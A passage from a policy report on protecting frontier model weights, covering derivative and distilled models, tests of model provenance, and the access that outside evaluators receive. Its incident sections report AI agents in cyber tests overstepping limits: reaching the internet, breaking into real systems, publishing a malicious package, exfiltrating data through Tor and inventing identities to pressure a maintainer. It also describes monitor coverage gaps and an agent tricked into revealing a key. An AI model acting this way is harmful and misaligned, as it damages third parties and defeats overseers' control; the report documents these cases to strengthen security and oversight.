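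The claim that "nobody outside the company has M's weights" can therefore remain true while a rival acquires a good part of M's ability. The student may also be less safe than M. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because the attacker chooses which answers to train on and has no reason to include the refusals. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also expects that as defences make distillation more expensive, stealing the weights will become more attractive by comparison.

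The method is the same when a developer trains the student itself, but the developer has custody of the resulting file and can apply every control it applies to M. Anthropic says that frontier companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers.

### The objection about harmless small models

A broad definition of M would include many harmless files, such as small student models that sort support tickets or flag spam. Protecting all of them as strictly as the flagship would waste effort, as it would for small misuse classifiers.

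New York's original clause gave a rough answer: it covered only students with similar capabilities and a compute cost above $5 million. The capability limit makes sense, but the cost limit is harder to defend, because distillation is attractive for making ability cheap. M's example student needs 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or about a million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip at 40% of its top speed. At $2 an hour that costs $2 million, so the clause would not cover the student even if it were as good at hacking as M.

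A better reply is to separate the decision to list a file from the decision to guard it closely. The developer could list every file computed from M's weights and every student that it trained on M's outputs, since an entry takes a minute. Each file would start with M's level of protection and keep it until someone showed that the file lacked M's dangerous abilities and that an attacker couldn't easily restore them. For a spam filter with a billion weights, a short standard test should be enough. One assessment could also cover a batch of similar students.

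This puts the burden of proof on people who want looser rules. Researchers who expect a long wait have a reason to call a new model an experiment and leave it off the list.

With such a rule in place, the developer could publish a more exact claim about Model M:

> These controls apply to Model M, every file computed from its weights, and every model we have trained on its outputs, except those that our tests show lack Model M's dangerous capabilities and cannot practically regain them.

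A claim that explicitly covers derivatives is longer than one about "the weights of Model M", and a communications team would probably want to shorten it. But with the longer claim, an auditor who found a helpful-only variant or a 4-bit copy on an unprotected server would know immediately that the developer had broken its commitment.

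## Testing whether one model descends from another

An auditor who finds an unlabelled or mislabelled file on an unprotected server has to establish that it came from Model M before relying on the developer's promise about derivatives. If someone else is running the suspect model on their own servers, the auditor may only be able to send it questions, without ever seeing the file.

### Hashes

The quickest check is to compare cryptographic hashes. SHA-256, a common method, reduces a file of any size to 64 characters. Nobody has publicly shown two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the suspect file's hash matches M's, the files are identical. At one gigabyte per second, hashing M's 2 terabytes takes about 33 minutes. The developer can give a regulator the hash without revealing the weights.

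A hash mismatch proves little, because changing any weight or saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash. Developers can partly solve this by hashing each weight matrix separately, so that a variant with a few altered layers still matches M in the others. But rounding every weight to 4 bits breaks all the matches.

### Comparing weights

A fine-tuned copy of M has weights close to M's, but a tester needs to know whether the similarity could be a coincidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides a statistical test for this. The null hypothesis is that the two models are independent, which is true if each began training from its own random weights. The test gives a p-value, the probability of finding at least as much similarity as observed if the null hypothesis is true.

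Calculating a p-value requires a null distribution, which is the range of similarity that unrelated models would show. Training hundreds of new models would be far too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues use shuffled copies of M instead. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations with their own weights. Reordering the units together with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. Because the starting weights are random, training could just as easily have produced the units in any other order, so a shuffled copy can stand in for a newly trained model. If the suspect is unrelated to M, it should be no closer to M's real order than to the shuffled ones.

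Suppose a layer has only four hidden units, with one weight each:

| Hidden unit | Weight in M | Weight in suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −0.7 | −0.6 |

1. The tester adds up the squared differences between the two columns, which gives 0.04.
2. The tester does the same for every possible order of M's units. There are 24, and the next closest, which swaps units 2 and 4, gives 0.10.
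3. The tester counts the orders that are at least as close as the real one. Only the real one qualifies, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 4%.

Four units can't give stronger evidence than that. A real layer has too many orders to try them all, and using 99 random shuffles instead can't give a p-value below 1%. Zhu and colleagues get much smaller values by pairing each hidden unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and checking whether the pairs come out in the original order. If the models are unrelated, the order is random. Zhu and colleagues then combine the results from all the layers.

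The test covered 21 public models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was below about 10^-308, too small for the software to represent. The p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. A tester can therefore choose the false-positive rate. If the test's assumptions hold, a threshold of one in a million should flag one unrelated pair in a million.

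Long fine-tuning didn't hide a model's origin from the test. Llemma, which descends from Meta's Llama 2, had trained on an additional 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also linked miqu-1-70b, the model that leaked from Mistral's customer, to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The leaked file was quantized, so the tested copy had probably been compressed, which suggests that the test can still work on compressed models.

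Models trained on the same data could cause false alarms. To check, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. Across four checkpoints and four versions of the test, the lowest p-value was 0.027, which is not unusually low among 16 results.

The exact test requires both models to have the same architecture, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat it without changing the model's answers. A more robust version works across architectures and withstood the disguises the researchers tried. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked like genuine p-values. It also works on pruned models, which developers make by removing parts of a larger model. Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 blocks of layers, to make Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28. The test matched all 28 blocks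 to their originals, showing which four Meta had dropped. For Llama 3.2 1B, it matched 13 of 16 blocks.

Neither version shows which model came first. A file related to M could be a descendant, an earlier checkpoint, or another model from the same base. The difference hardly matters for a claim that covers everything made from M's training run. But if the developer had built M on a public base model, thousands of other people's fine-tunes of that base would also test as related. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to recover finer family relationships from weights and argues that existing approaches often fail to distinguish these relationships. *modelDNA* (2026) also aims to identify the parents of a merged model.

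All of these tests need both sets of weights. Anyone can run them on open models. For a closed model like M, an auditor or regulator could run them on the developer's machines and take away only the result.

### Asking the suspect questions

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. The test sends the same random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models. It avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue the same way. It then counts how often each model's next token matches the suspect's. It concludes that the suspect descends from the possible parent only if that model matches significantly more often than every control.

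Suppose the suspect agrees with M on 300 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 240. If M and the control were equally similar to the suspect, a gap this large in M's favour would occur about 0.1% of the time, so the test would classify the suspect as a derivative. If the suspect had agreed with the control on 280 prompts, the probability would be about 16%, and the test would not classify it as a derivative.

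On more than 600 public models, with 3,000 prompts each, the tester found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct. Choosing more revealing prompts cut the number needed to 500. When the tester used only four randomly chosen controls, the share of positive results that were correct fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on the other, which included many specialised models. Two medical models may agree because they share a subject, so a tester needs other medical models as controls. The largest models had 4 billion weights, so these figures may not hold for a model of M's size.

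*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a newer method that looks for shared mistakes. It uses multiple-choice questions that the source model answers wrongly but confidently, and that unrelated models rarely answer the same way. In one example with 40 questions, a fine-tuned version of the source gave the same answer to 39, and an unrelated model to 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the models ran with varied prompts and settings, it detected 93.5% at the same false-positive rate.

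A 1% false-positive rate is good for testing one suspected model but poor for searching through many. If a regulator tested 1,000 models and 10 came from M, the method would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 10 that didn't come from M. A positive result would therefore be a reason to ask for the weights, but not enough to justify an accusation.

Zhang and colleagues use the source model's logits, its scores for each possible next token, to choose the questions, but they need only ordinary text answers from the suspect model. A developer, or an auditor with deep access to M, could prepare the questions and let someone else ask them. The questions have to stay private because neither this method nor the next-token test is designed for an opponent who knows the questions and alters the suspect model's answers.

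### Using the order of the training data

Models memorize recent training examples slightly better than older ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test for descent. The test takes a sample of the developer's training examples, measures the likelihood the suspect model assigns to each, and checks whether examples from later in training tend to get higher likelihoods. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model's likelihoods can correlate with the training order only by chance, so the p-value is exact.

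The correlation is typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples to detect it. The strength of the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. At a correlation of 0.01, a thousand examples give a result 0.3 standard errors from zero, and a million give 10. Comparing the suspect model with an unrelated reference model reduces the number of examples needed by about a factor of ten.

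Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million. Three of the weakest results came from models whose makers had hidden their origin but also made them much worse at predicting text. The test also turned up a likely labelling error in pythia-2.8b-deduped, a public model that researchers often use. It had apparently been trained on a different version of the dataset from the one in its documentation (p = 10^-60). A developer could use the same test to check the labels in its own register.

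The test can also work on text alone, without access to the suspect model, but it then takes a lot of text or a lot of computation. One version needs several hundred thousand tokens of the suspect's text. Another needs only a few hundred, but the tester must repeat the last part of the original training several times with the data reshuffled. For M, each repeat of just the last 1% would take 3 × 10^24 operations, about twice what it took to train the example student.

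All versions of the test need the developer's record of the order in which it used its training data, which companies tend to keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check the result.

### Planted fingerprints

A developer can also mark a model, for example by training it to complete a secret prompt with a secret random string. An unrelated model has practically no chance of producing the string, so a match is strong evidence of descent. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) proposes a less conspicuous mark. The developer trains the model to organise its conclusions on a chosen subject according to private templates, then looks for the templates across many answers to ordinary questions.

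Further training can weaken planted marks, and the developer has to add them before anyone copies the model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points out that marks may also affect performance and can't protect models already released. If M's developer planted a mark during fine-tuning, it would appear in the released model and in variants made from it, but not in the base model or the 540 pretraining checkpoints. A mark is probably most useful on a copy that the developer is about to hand over, since a different mark for each recipient could show whose copy leaked. Mistral had watermarked the copy that became miqu.

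| Test | What it needs | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The suspect file and M's hash | Anyone with the file, if the developer publishes the hash |
| Weight comparison | Both sets of weights | The public for open models; for M, its developer, or an auditor or regulator on its machines |
| Next-token agreement | Queries to M, the suspect and control models | Anyone, if M and the suspect are open to the public |
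| Shared mistakes | M's logits and queries to the suspect | The developer, or an auditor or regulator with deep access |
| Training order | Part of M's training data in order, and queries to the suspect | The developer, or anyone who gets the data from it |
| Planted fingerprint | The secret and queries to the suspect | The developer, or anyone it trusts with the secret |

### Why distilled students are harder to detect

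Zhu and colleagues treat a student model as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights, so their test would classify it as unrelated to M even if M generated all its training data. But if the developer built the student from M's own layers, the test would link the two. It linked GPT-2 to distilgpt2, a smaller distilled version, presumably because distilgpt2 started from some of GPT-2's layers.

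A student whose answers resemble M's may not have learned from M. Many models have learned from text by the same few popular models, so a student can resemble several possible teachers. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, partly address this problem by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They measure how surprising several candidate teachers' answers are to each version. If the average surprise per token fell from 1.20 to 0.80 on M's answers, and from 1.10 to 0.95 on a rival's, the drop for M would be 0.25 larger, making M the likelier teacher.

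When the true teacher was one of four candidates, the method picked it for all 19 students the researchers had trained. In a separate trial, 32 training examples from the teacher were enough to leave a detectable trace. Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher was harder, because the researchers had to set a threshold for the top candidate's lead. The threshold gave the right answer in 82.9% of cases for new students of familiar teachers, but in only 60.5% for new teachers, where guessing would score 50%. A stricter rule, which required matching results from two sets of prompts, produced no false detections in 19 trials with new students but five in 19 with new teachers.

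The stricter rule also identified DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher of six of seven public models distilled from it. But R1 shows its full reasoning, and when the researchers used only its final answers, the method identified R1 as the teacher of none of them. Outsiders usually can't get a closed model's full reasoning. Its developer can, but it is unclear how well the test would work on a student that learned only from summaries of that reasoning. The method also needs the suspect model's logits and a suitable earlier version of it, which a rival with a closed model is unlikely to provide.

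In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) test whether a suspect model was distilled from a teacher model. They train two groups of comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning and one on reference answers alone, and check which group the suspect resembles. The test detected every distilled suspect at a 2% significance level. The result is preliminary and covers one teacher with 7 billion weights and suspects with 3 billion.

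When M's developer trained the student itself, the training records are better evidence than any of these tests. Statistical detection matters mainly when the records are missing or belong to someone else.

In the table below, "probably" marks an inference from how a test works.

| Derivative of M | Hash | Weight comparison | Queries | Planted fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if M had one |
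| 4-bit copy | No | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Helpful-only or other fine-tuned variant | No | Yes, even after long training | Usually | Unless training has weakened it |
| Adapter file on its own | No | No | Only when attached to M | Only when attached to M |
| Merged model | No | Probably | Yes, by training order, if the parents share a base | Uncertain |
| Pruned model | No | Yes, with the robust version | Probably | Uncertain |
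| Student built from M's layers | No | Probably | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Student with its own random start | No | No | Sometimes, with an earlier version of the student and M's reasoning | Only if M's answers carried the mark |

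## Access for government institutes and outside evaluators

Government institutes and outside evaluators often test versions of a model that customers never see, and a thief would want these versions too. A test puts a copy outside the developer's control only if the tester gets custody of the weights.

### What testers receive

The published accounts that describe this access mostly refer to endpoints. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) used OpenAI's API to query the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with safeguards removed. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

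The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) can switch off developers' cyber classifiers because it is a "trusted testing partner", according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In July 2026 it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the classifiers off, in configurations that neither developer sells. It has also tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The incident report doesn't specify who hosted the weights. When the July tests went wrong, AISI "disabled internal access to the most capable models". That sounds like cutting off an endpoint, although an organisation could also disable access to files on its own servers.

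AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that give it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement didn't specify whether "access" meant using an endpoint or receiving the model files, or which safeguards would be turned off.

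Apollo Research tests models for deception and similar behaviour. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is long enough to run existing tests, but usually too short to design new ones.

Irregular, a security company, builds simulated networks for models to attack, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both run tests in them. The weights don't have to be in the simulated network, because the model can stay on the developer's servers while a program in the network sends it a description of the situation, receives a command in reply and runs it.

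| Tester | Versions tested | Safeguards off | Custody of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol: final checkpoint and "railfree" version | Presumably some, in the railfree version | No, API access |
| AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; earlier, a pre-release Opus 4.5 | Cyber classifiers, in the July 2026 tests | Unclear, probably an endpoint |
| CAISI | Major new models, before and after release | Unclear | Unclear |
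| Apollo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unclear | Probably not, since Anthropic gives evaluators API access |
| Irregular | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model, in its test environment | Classifiers and misuse monitoring | Probably not |

Confidentiality rules explain some of the gaps. METR did its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. In describing how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) warns its staff that even confirming they *don't* have access to something can give information away. An official who wants to know what a tester holds should therefore ask the developer, or get the developer to release the tester from confidentiality before asking the tester.

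Endpoint access still affects the list of copies, because the developer has to load the version being tested somewhere. AISI's tests of Mythos 5 with classifiers off could have used the same files that serve the public as Fable 5. But the developer has to store a helpful-only variant or a pre-release snapshot separately and run it on a server throughout the test. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need stable access to the same version, even after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat their results. Providing this access would keep an old snapshot in use long after the developer would otherwise have deleted it.

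### What the EU Code promises evaluators

Appendix 3.4 of Europe's *Code of Practice* (2025) calls for signatories to give evaluation teams "adequate access" to the model. This includes, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, chains of thought and logits, along with the version that has the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The appendix also calls for enough time, and gives 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo and AISI had about a quarter of that time to evaluate Sonnet 4.5.

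Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent outside evaluators. Signatories have to use such evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. They are also exempt if they looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint one.

The words "as appropriate" leave the first judgement to the developer, and they can also be read as qualifying access to the least-safeguarded version. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to give the phrase a definite meaning. The developer can provide everything on the Code's list without handing over weights, because it can compute activations and gradients on its own machines and send only the results.

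The Code also requires evaluators to have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols" and to agree to protect commercial secrets if their work involves them. It does not specify a security level, so a developer could accept anything from a short written policy to an audited system. The developer must consider how deeper access could endanger the model and take suitable precautions.

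Under Appendix 3.5, evaluators receive access "without prejudice to Appendix 4.4, point (1)", which requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. An evaluator therefore can't cite Appendix 3.5 to avoid a check. Read literally, point (1) doesn't cover staff of a government institute, because they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer, but that reading would leave the cross-reference with little purpose. Someone who runs their own training code alongside the weights probably needs a check under this clause, while someone who only sends questions to an endpoint probably doesn't.

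Appendix 4.3 covers interfaces that can reach the weights. The developer authorises only the people and software that need access, and checks the authorisations at least every six months. That interval is long compared with an evaluation. If the developer checks its list on 1 June and a 20-day evaluation ends on 26 June, an evaluator's forgotten account could stay open until 1 December.

Appendix 3.5 bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's express permission. The rule protects the test, since a developer that kept the questions could train the model to pass them. But it also makes supervision harder, because the inputs and outputs would show whether someone was misusing a version without safeguards, or whether the model was attacking something it shouldn't. An evaluator could resolve this by agreeing to a narrow automated monitor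 that alerts the developer without storing the questions.

### Breaches from test environments

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations and found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet from Irregular's environment, or while interacting with it, and broken into real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) groups the six runs into three incidents. Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

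Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

The three models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses on released models. They kept their safety training, so they weren't helpful-only versions. One was generally available, one was open only to selected users, and one was internal. A claim about who can use "our released models" would have left out the internal model, even though it was running in another company's test environment.

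OpenAI had a similar problem with the same supplier. Country News reports that a misconfiguration by Irregular let OpenAI's agents connect to the internet. When one company builds environments for several developers, an error can affect models from all of them.

In the incident AISI reported on 4 August, by contrast, it had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

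| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. Some faulty prompts led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left messages and reusable accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used.

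The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months.

None of these accounts reports that anyone took weights, and Anthropic states that Claude didn't copy itself out or deliberately try to escape. AISI's sandbox, which isolates a test from other systems, also held. The failures were in controls on use, including network settings, instructions about what was in scope, and live monitoring. None of these incidents would have contradicted a developer's claim that only its own staff could reach its weights.

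The developers could also see little of what testers were doing. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had not yet reviewed AISI's transcripts when it wrote its August risk report. The cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in a category of traffic where one of its automated monitors covered only 0.2% of the traffic. If that monitor sampled model calls at random, it would have had a 37% chance of missing a 500-call run entirely. Anthropic maintains that its normal safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its own three incidents. In a letter from Congress, Casar (2026) says outsiders cannot check this claim without the logs.

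### Keys and transcripts at METR

An evaluator that does not hold a model's weights still holds other things worth stealing. METR sorts its data into four classes by sensitivity, and the third includes API keys that give access to non-public models, hidden chains of thought and models without production safeguards. Weights do not appear in any of the four classes, which is consistent with METR working through endpoints.

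METR (2026) disclosed in August 2026 that an attacker had stolen a less sensitive API key that March. A researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login, and the attacker found the server and asked an agent for its key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models. METR was slow to notice because its staff were used to heavy usage and strange error messages from large evaluations, and because the credits were free, so no bill arrived.

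At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, $600,000 buys 24 billion tokens, or 480,000 transcripts of 50,000 tokens. That is 48 times the volume in Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack. The stolen key gave access only to public models. A key that gave access to a model's raw reasoning would be much more useful for distillation.

In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, phishing and automated searches for flaws in METR's public services. In the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of its evaluation results, which mistakenly included some output from non-public models. An independent researcher reported the flaw. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it, although they had probed the same service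 in passing.

METR's controls for sensitive models are stricter than the ones that failed in March. Only the researchers on an evaluation can query the model or see its output. Logins require hardware-backed keys, and an internal proxy checks authorisation for every request. METR runs background and reference checks when it hires, and reviews access periodically. An outside auditor has certified METR under SOC 2 Type I, which assesses whether controls are suitably designed at one point in time, not how well they work over months.

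The researcher whose server was attacked had no access to sensitive models, so the separation between classes limited the damage. But METR hired a security lead after the incidents, and a research nonprofit may not be able to defend itself as well as a company with a large security department. If METR had held weights in May, the developer's claim about protecting them would have depended on METR's defences too.

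### Anthropic's conditions for partners

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models after the July incidents. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic published the practices on 31 August and says it also follows them internally.

By default, a test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model's API. Before each evaluation, the partner verifies this and has the model look for ways out, under close supervision. The partner also checks that the task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for other routes. Every prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions, which may turn out to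 be false. During the run, a monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If it detects a violation, it ends the test and alerts a person.

The API keys stay outside the sandbox. A separate program can add the key to each request as it leaves, so the agent never has the key and can't reveal it. This would have stopped the trick that worked on METR's agent in March, though the conditions wouldn't have applied there because METR was using public models.

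These measures respond directly to what went wrong in July. They cover what the model does during a test but omit most of what an official would need for the list of copies. The published conditions don't mention weights or specify which version a partner may use, who at the partner may use it, what vetting those people need, or when access ends. Omitting weights is reasonable if every partner works through the API, as the wording implies. It would still be worth adding a sentence confirming that no partner ever receives weights, though a private contract may already contain one.

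The conditions apply to partners that run cyber evaluations in their own environments. Partners that use Mythos 5 for defensive work also have a model without cyber safeguards, and in August Anthropic was still developing rules for those partners.

### A checklist for one evaluator

A reviewer can describe a developer's relationship with one tester in six entries. In the example below, an institute tests the helpful-only variant of the imaginary Model M from 1 to 26 June.

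| Entry | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Helpful-only variant of the 20 May release candidate, with its hash and the tester's codename | Hash of the file that the test servers loaded |
| Custody | Developer holds the weights; institute has an endpoint | List of machines that load the file and who administers them |
| Safeguards off | No refusal training, cyber classifiers off, abuse alerts on | Dated settings for the endpoint |
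| Who at the tester | Six named people, two of them allowed to fine-tune, both with background checks | Access log, compared with the list of names |
| End date | 26 June, when the keys expire | Expiry setting, and a request that fails on 27 June |
| Proof of return | Keys revoked, test copy deleted or registered, transcripts handled as agreed | Revocation record, register entry and the tester's signed statement |

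METR gives each non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and uses it even in conversations where everyone knows which model it is. This is a sensible precaution, but the developer's records and the tester's may then use different names for the same model, so a reviewer needs one document that lists both names.

The entry for safeguards should list each one separately, because "reduced safeguards" could mean either a switched-off filter or a separate helpful-only model file. It should also say whether logging remains on, because without logs nobody can later check who used the model against the agreed list of people.

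The last entry depends heavily on who held the weights. If the institute used an endpoint, the developer can revoke the keys and confirm that they no longer work. If the institute received a file, it could return the disk, delete its copy and sign a statement, but a forgotten backup might still exist. Until there is better evidence of deletion, the developer should keep the institute's machines in its register and note when the institute reported deleting the file.

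Transcripts also need an entry because the tester keeps them on its own systems. They contain no weights, but they may include the model's raw reasoning or a working method for getting around a safeguard. The tester has good reason to keep some of them in case the developer disputes its conclusions. The agreement could let it keep the transcripts that support its published findings and require it to delete the rest after a fixed period.

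### Deeper access and exposure

Charnock and colleagues make a strong case that evaluators need more than a public endpoint. Filters can hide what a model can do, and rate limits can prevent enough runs for a reliable result. A test can therefore miss a dangerous ability, and the developer may release the model because of that result. Fine-tuning a model on relevant data gives a better estimate of the most it could do, and examining its activations can reveal weaknesses that questions alone don't. More time also reduces false alarms, because evaluators can rerun tests that overstated a danger.

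The same paper describes the risks. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack. A leak could expose methods for getting past classifiers. Detailed outputs such as token probabilities can reveal parts of a model's architecture, and with full access to activations and gradients, an evaluator might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

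These risks don't all grow together. Removing safeguards raises the risk of misuse but doesn't give anyone more access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues place helpful-only models and training checkpoints at the shallowest level of access, where evaluators only send inputs and read outputs. Needing a model without safeguards is therefore not a reason for evaluators to hold its weights. For methods that require deeper access, they suggest an API that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or a visit to the developer's site. They also recommend accounts that expire automatically and give each evaluator only the access the work requires.

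The better argument for letting evaluators hold the weights comes from their own needs. A government that tests a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons may have to use questions it can't send to a company's servers. An evaluator that relies on the developer's endpoint also has to trust that it runs the promised version, without hidden changes. An evaluator with its own copy could check the file's hash and run any test privately. A well-protected government facility might reasonably hold weights for such work, if the developer lists it on its register and it is at least as secure as the developer. For most other tests, a copy would create another place to steal the weights from, and the tester would learn little more than through a good endpoint.

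Tighter conditions on use can also make tests less realistic. AISI allowed internet access to imitate what a capable human attacker could do, and a model in a sealed network may perform worse than it would in the real world. AISI now plans precise network controls for its cyber tests and will require a justification each time internet access is allowed. Anthropic also allows exceptions, and will work with evaluators to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. Both approaches keep some realism, but they depend on monitors that neither organisation had in place in July.

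Evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. METR lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of which involved the developer. The other three were all on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. For closed models, an evaluator that insisted on tougher terms could lose its access. A legal right like the one in Appendix 3.5 is therefore more valuable than its vague wording suggests.

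### Embedded evaluators

In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for a period and can examine systems that an endpoint doesn't expose, so embedding could give them deep access without sending any weights outside the company.

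There is little evidence of how the companies have carried this out. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications up to 5 November, includes one project of roughly this kind after the pledges. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and had found several new ones. In the entry, METR doesn't present the project as part of the pledge, and the work could have been arranged before September. A METR employee had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic by March, six months before Amodei's essay.

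The same list includes METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, published on 20 October and 5 November. Evaluators can review a report from outside the company. METR lists short projects and document reviews, and on this evidence the pledges have not yet produced a visible standing placement at either company. Other evaluators may have arrangements that METR's list wouldn't show.

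Companies had begun to give evaluators closer access before the pledges. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than it had in earlier evaluations. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (unauthorised agents running without the company's knowledge), but not robust ones. An evaluator with only a public endpoint could hardly have investigated this.

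An embedded evaluator also has an account on the developer's systems. If that account can reach the weights, or the systems that control access to them, the developer should count the evaluator among the people with access, and the Code's reservation about background checks applies in substance. A claim that only "authorised staff" can reach the weights would then be wrong unless "staff" includes visitors. The six-entry checklist suits both a three-week visit and a remote test, though for a visit the last entry should also cover returning the badge and laptop.

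## Deep access for safety and interpretability researchers

Evaluators mostly measure a model's behavior, while interpretability researchers study how the model produces it. Researchers can do most interpretability work without custody of the weights, although Thiergart and colleagues hold that it requires direct access to them.

### Six levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, borrow three terms from software testing. With black-box access, a researcher sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access adds all of it, including the weights. The paper also defines "de facto white-box" access, which lets the researcher run any process on the model but not copy its weights. According to the paper's table of audit techniques, this allows every test that full white-box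 access allows.

Developers can give researchers different levels of access. The shallowest is sampled text, which is enough for most capability tests, including METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sampled text exposes none of the weights, although a rival could use it to distill the model.

A developer can also return token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next token is. Charnock and colleagues note that these make test results less noisy. Zhang and colleagues used logits, which are closely related, to choose questions for their shared-mistakes test. Researchers have shown that detailed outputs can reveal part of a model's parameters. Developers can reduce this risk by returning only the few most likely tokens, rounding their probabilities and limiting how many queries each account can make.

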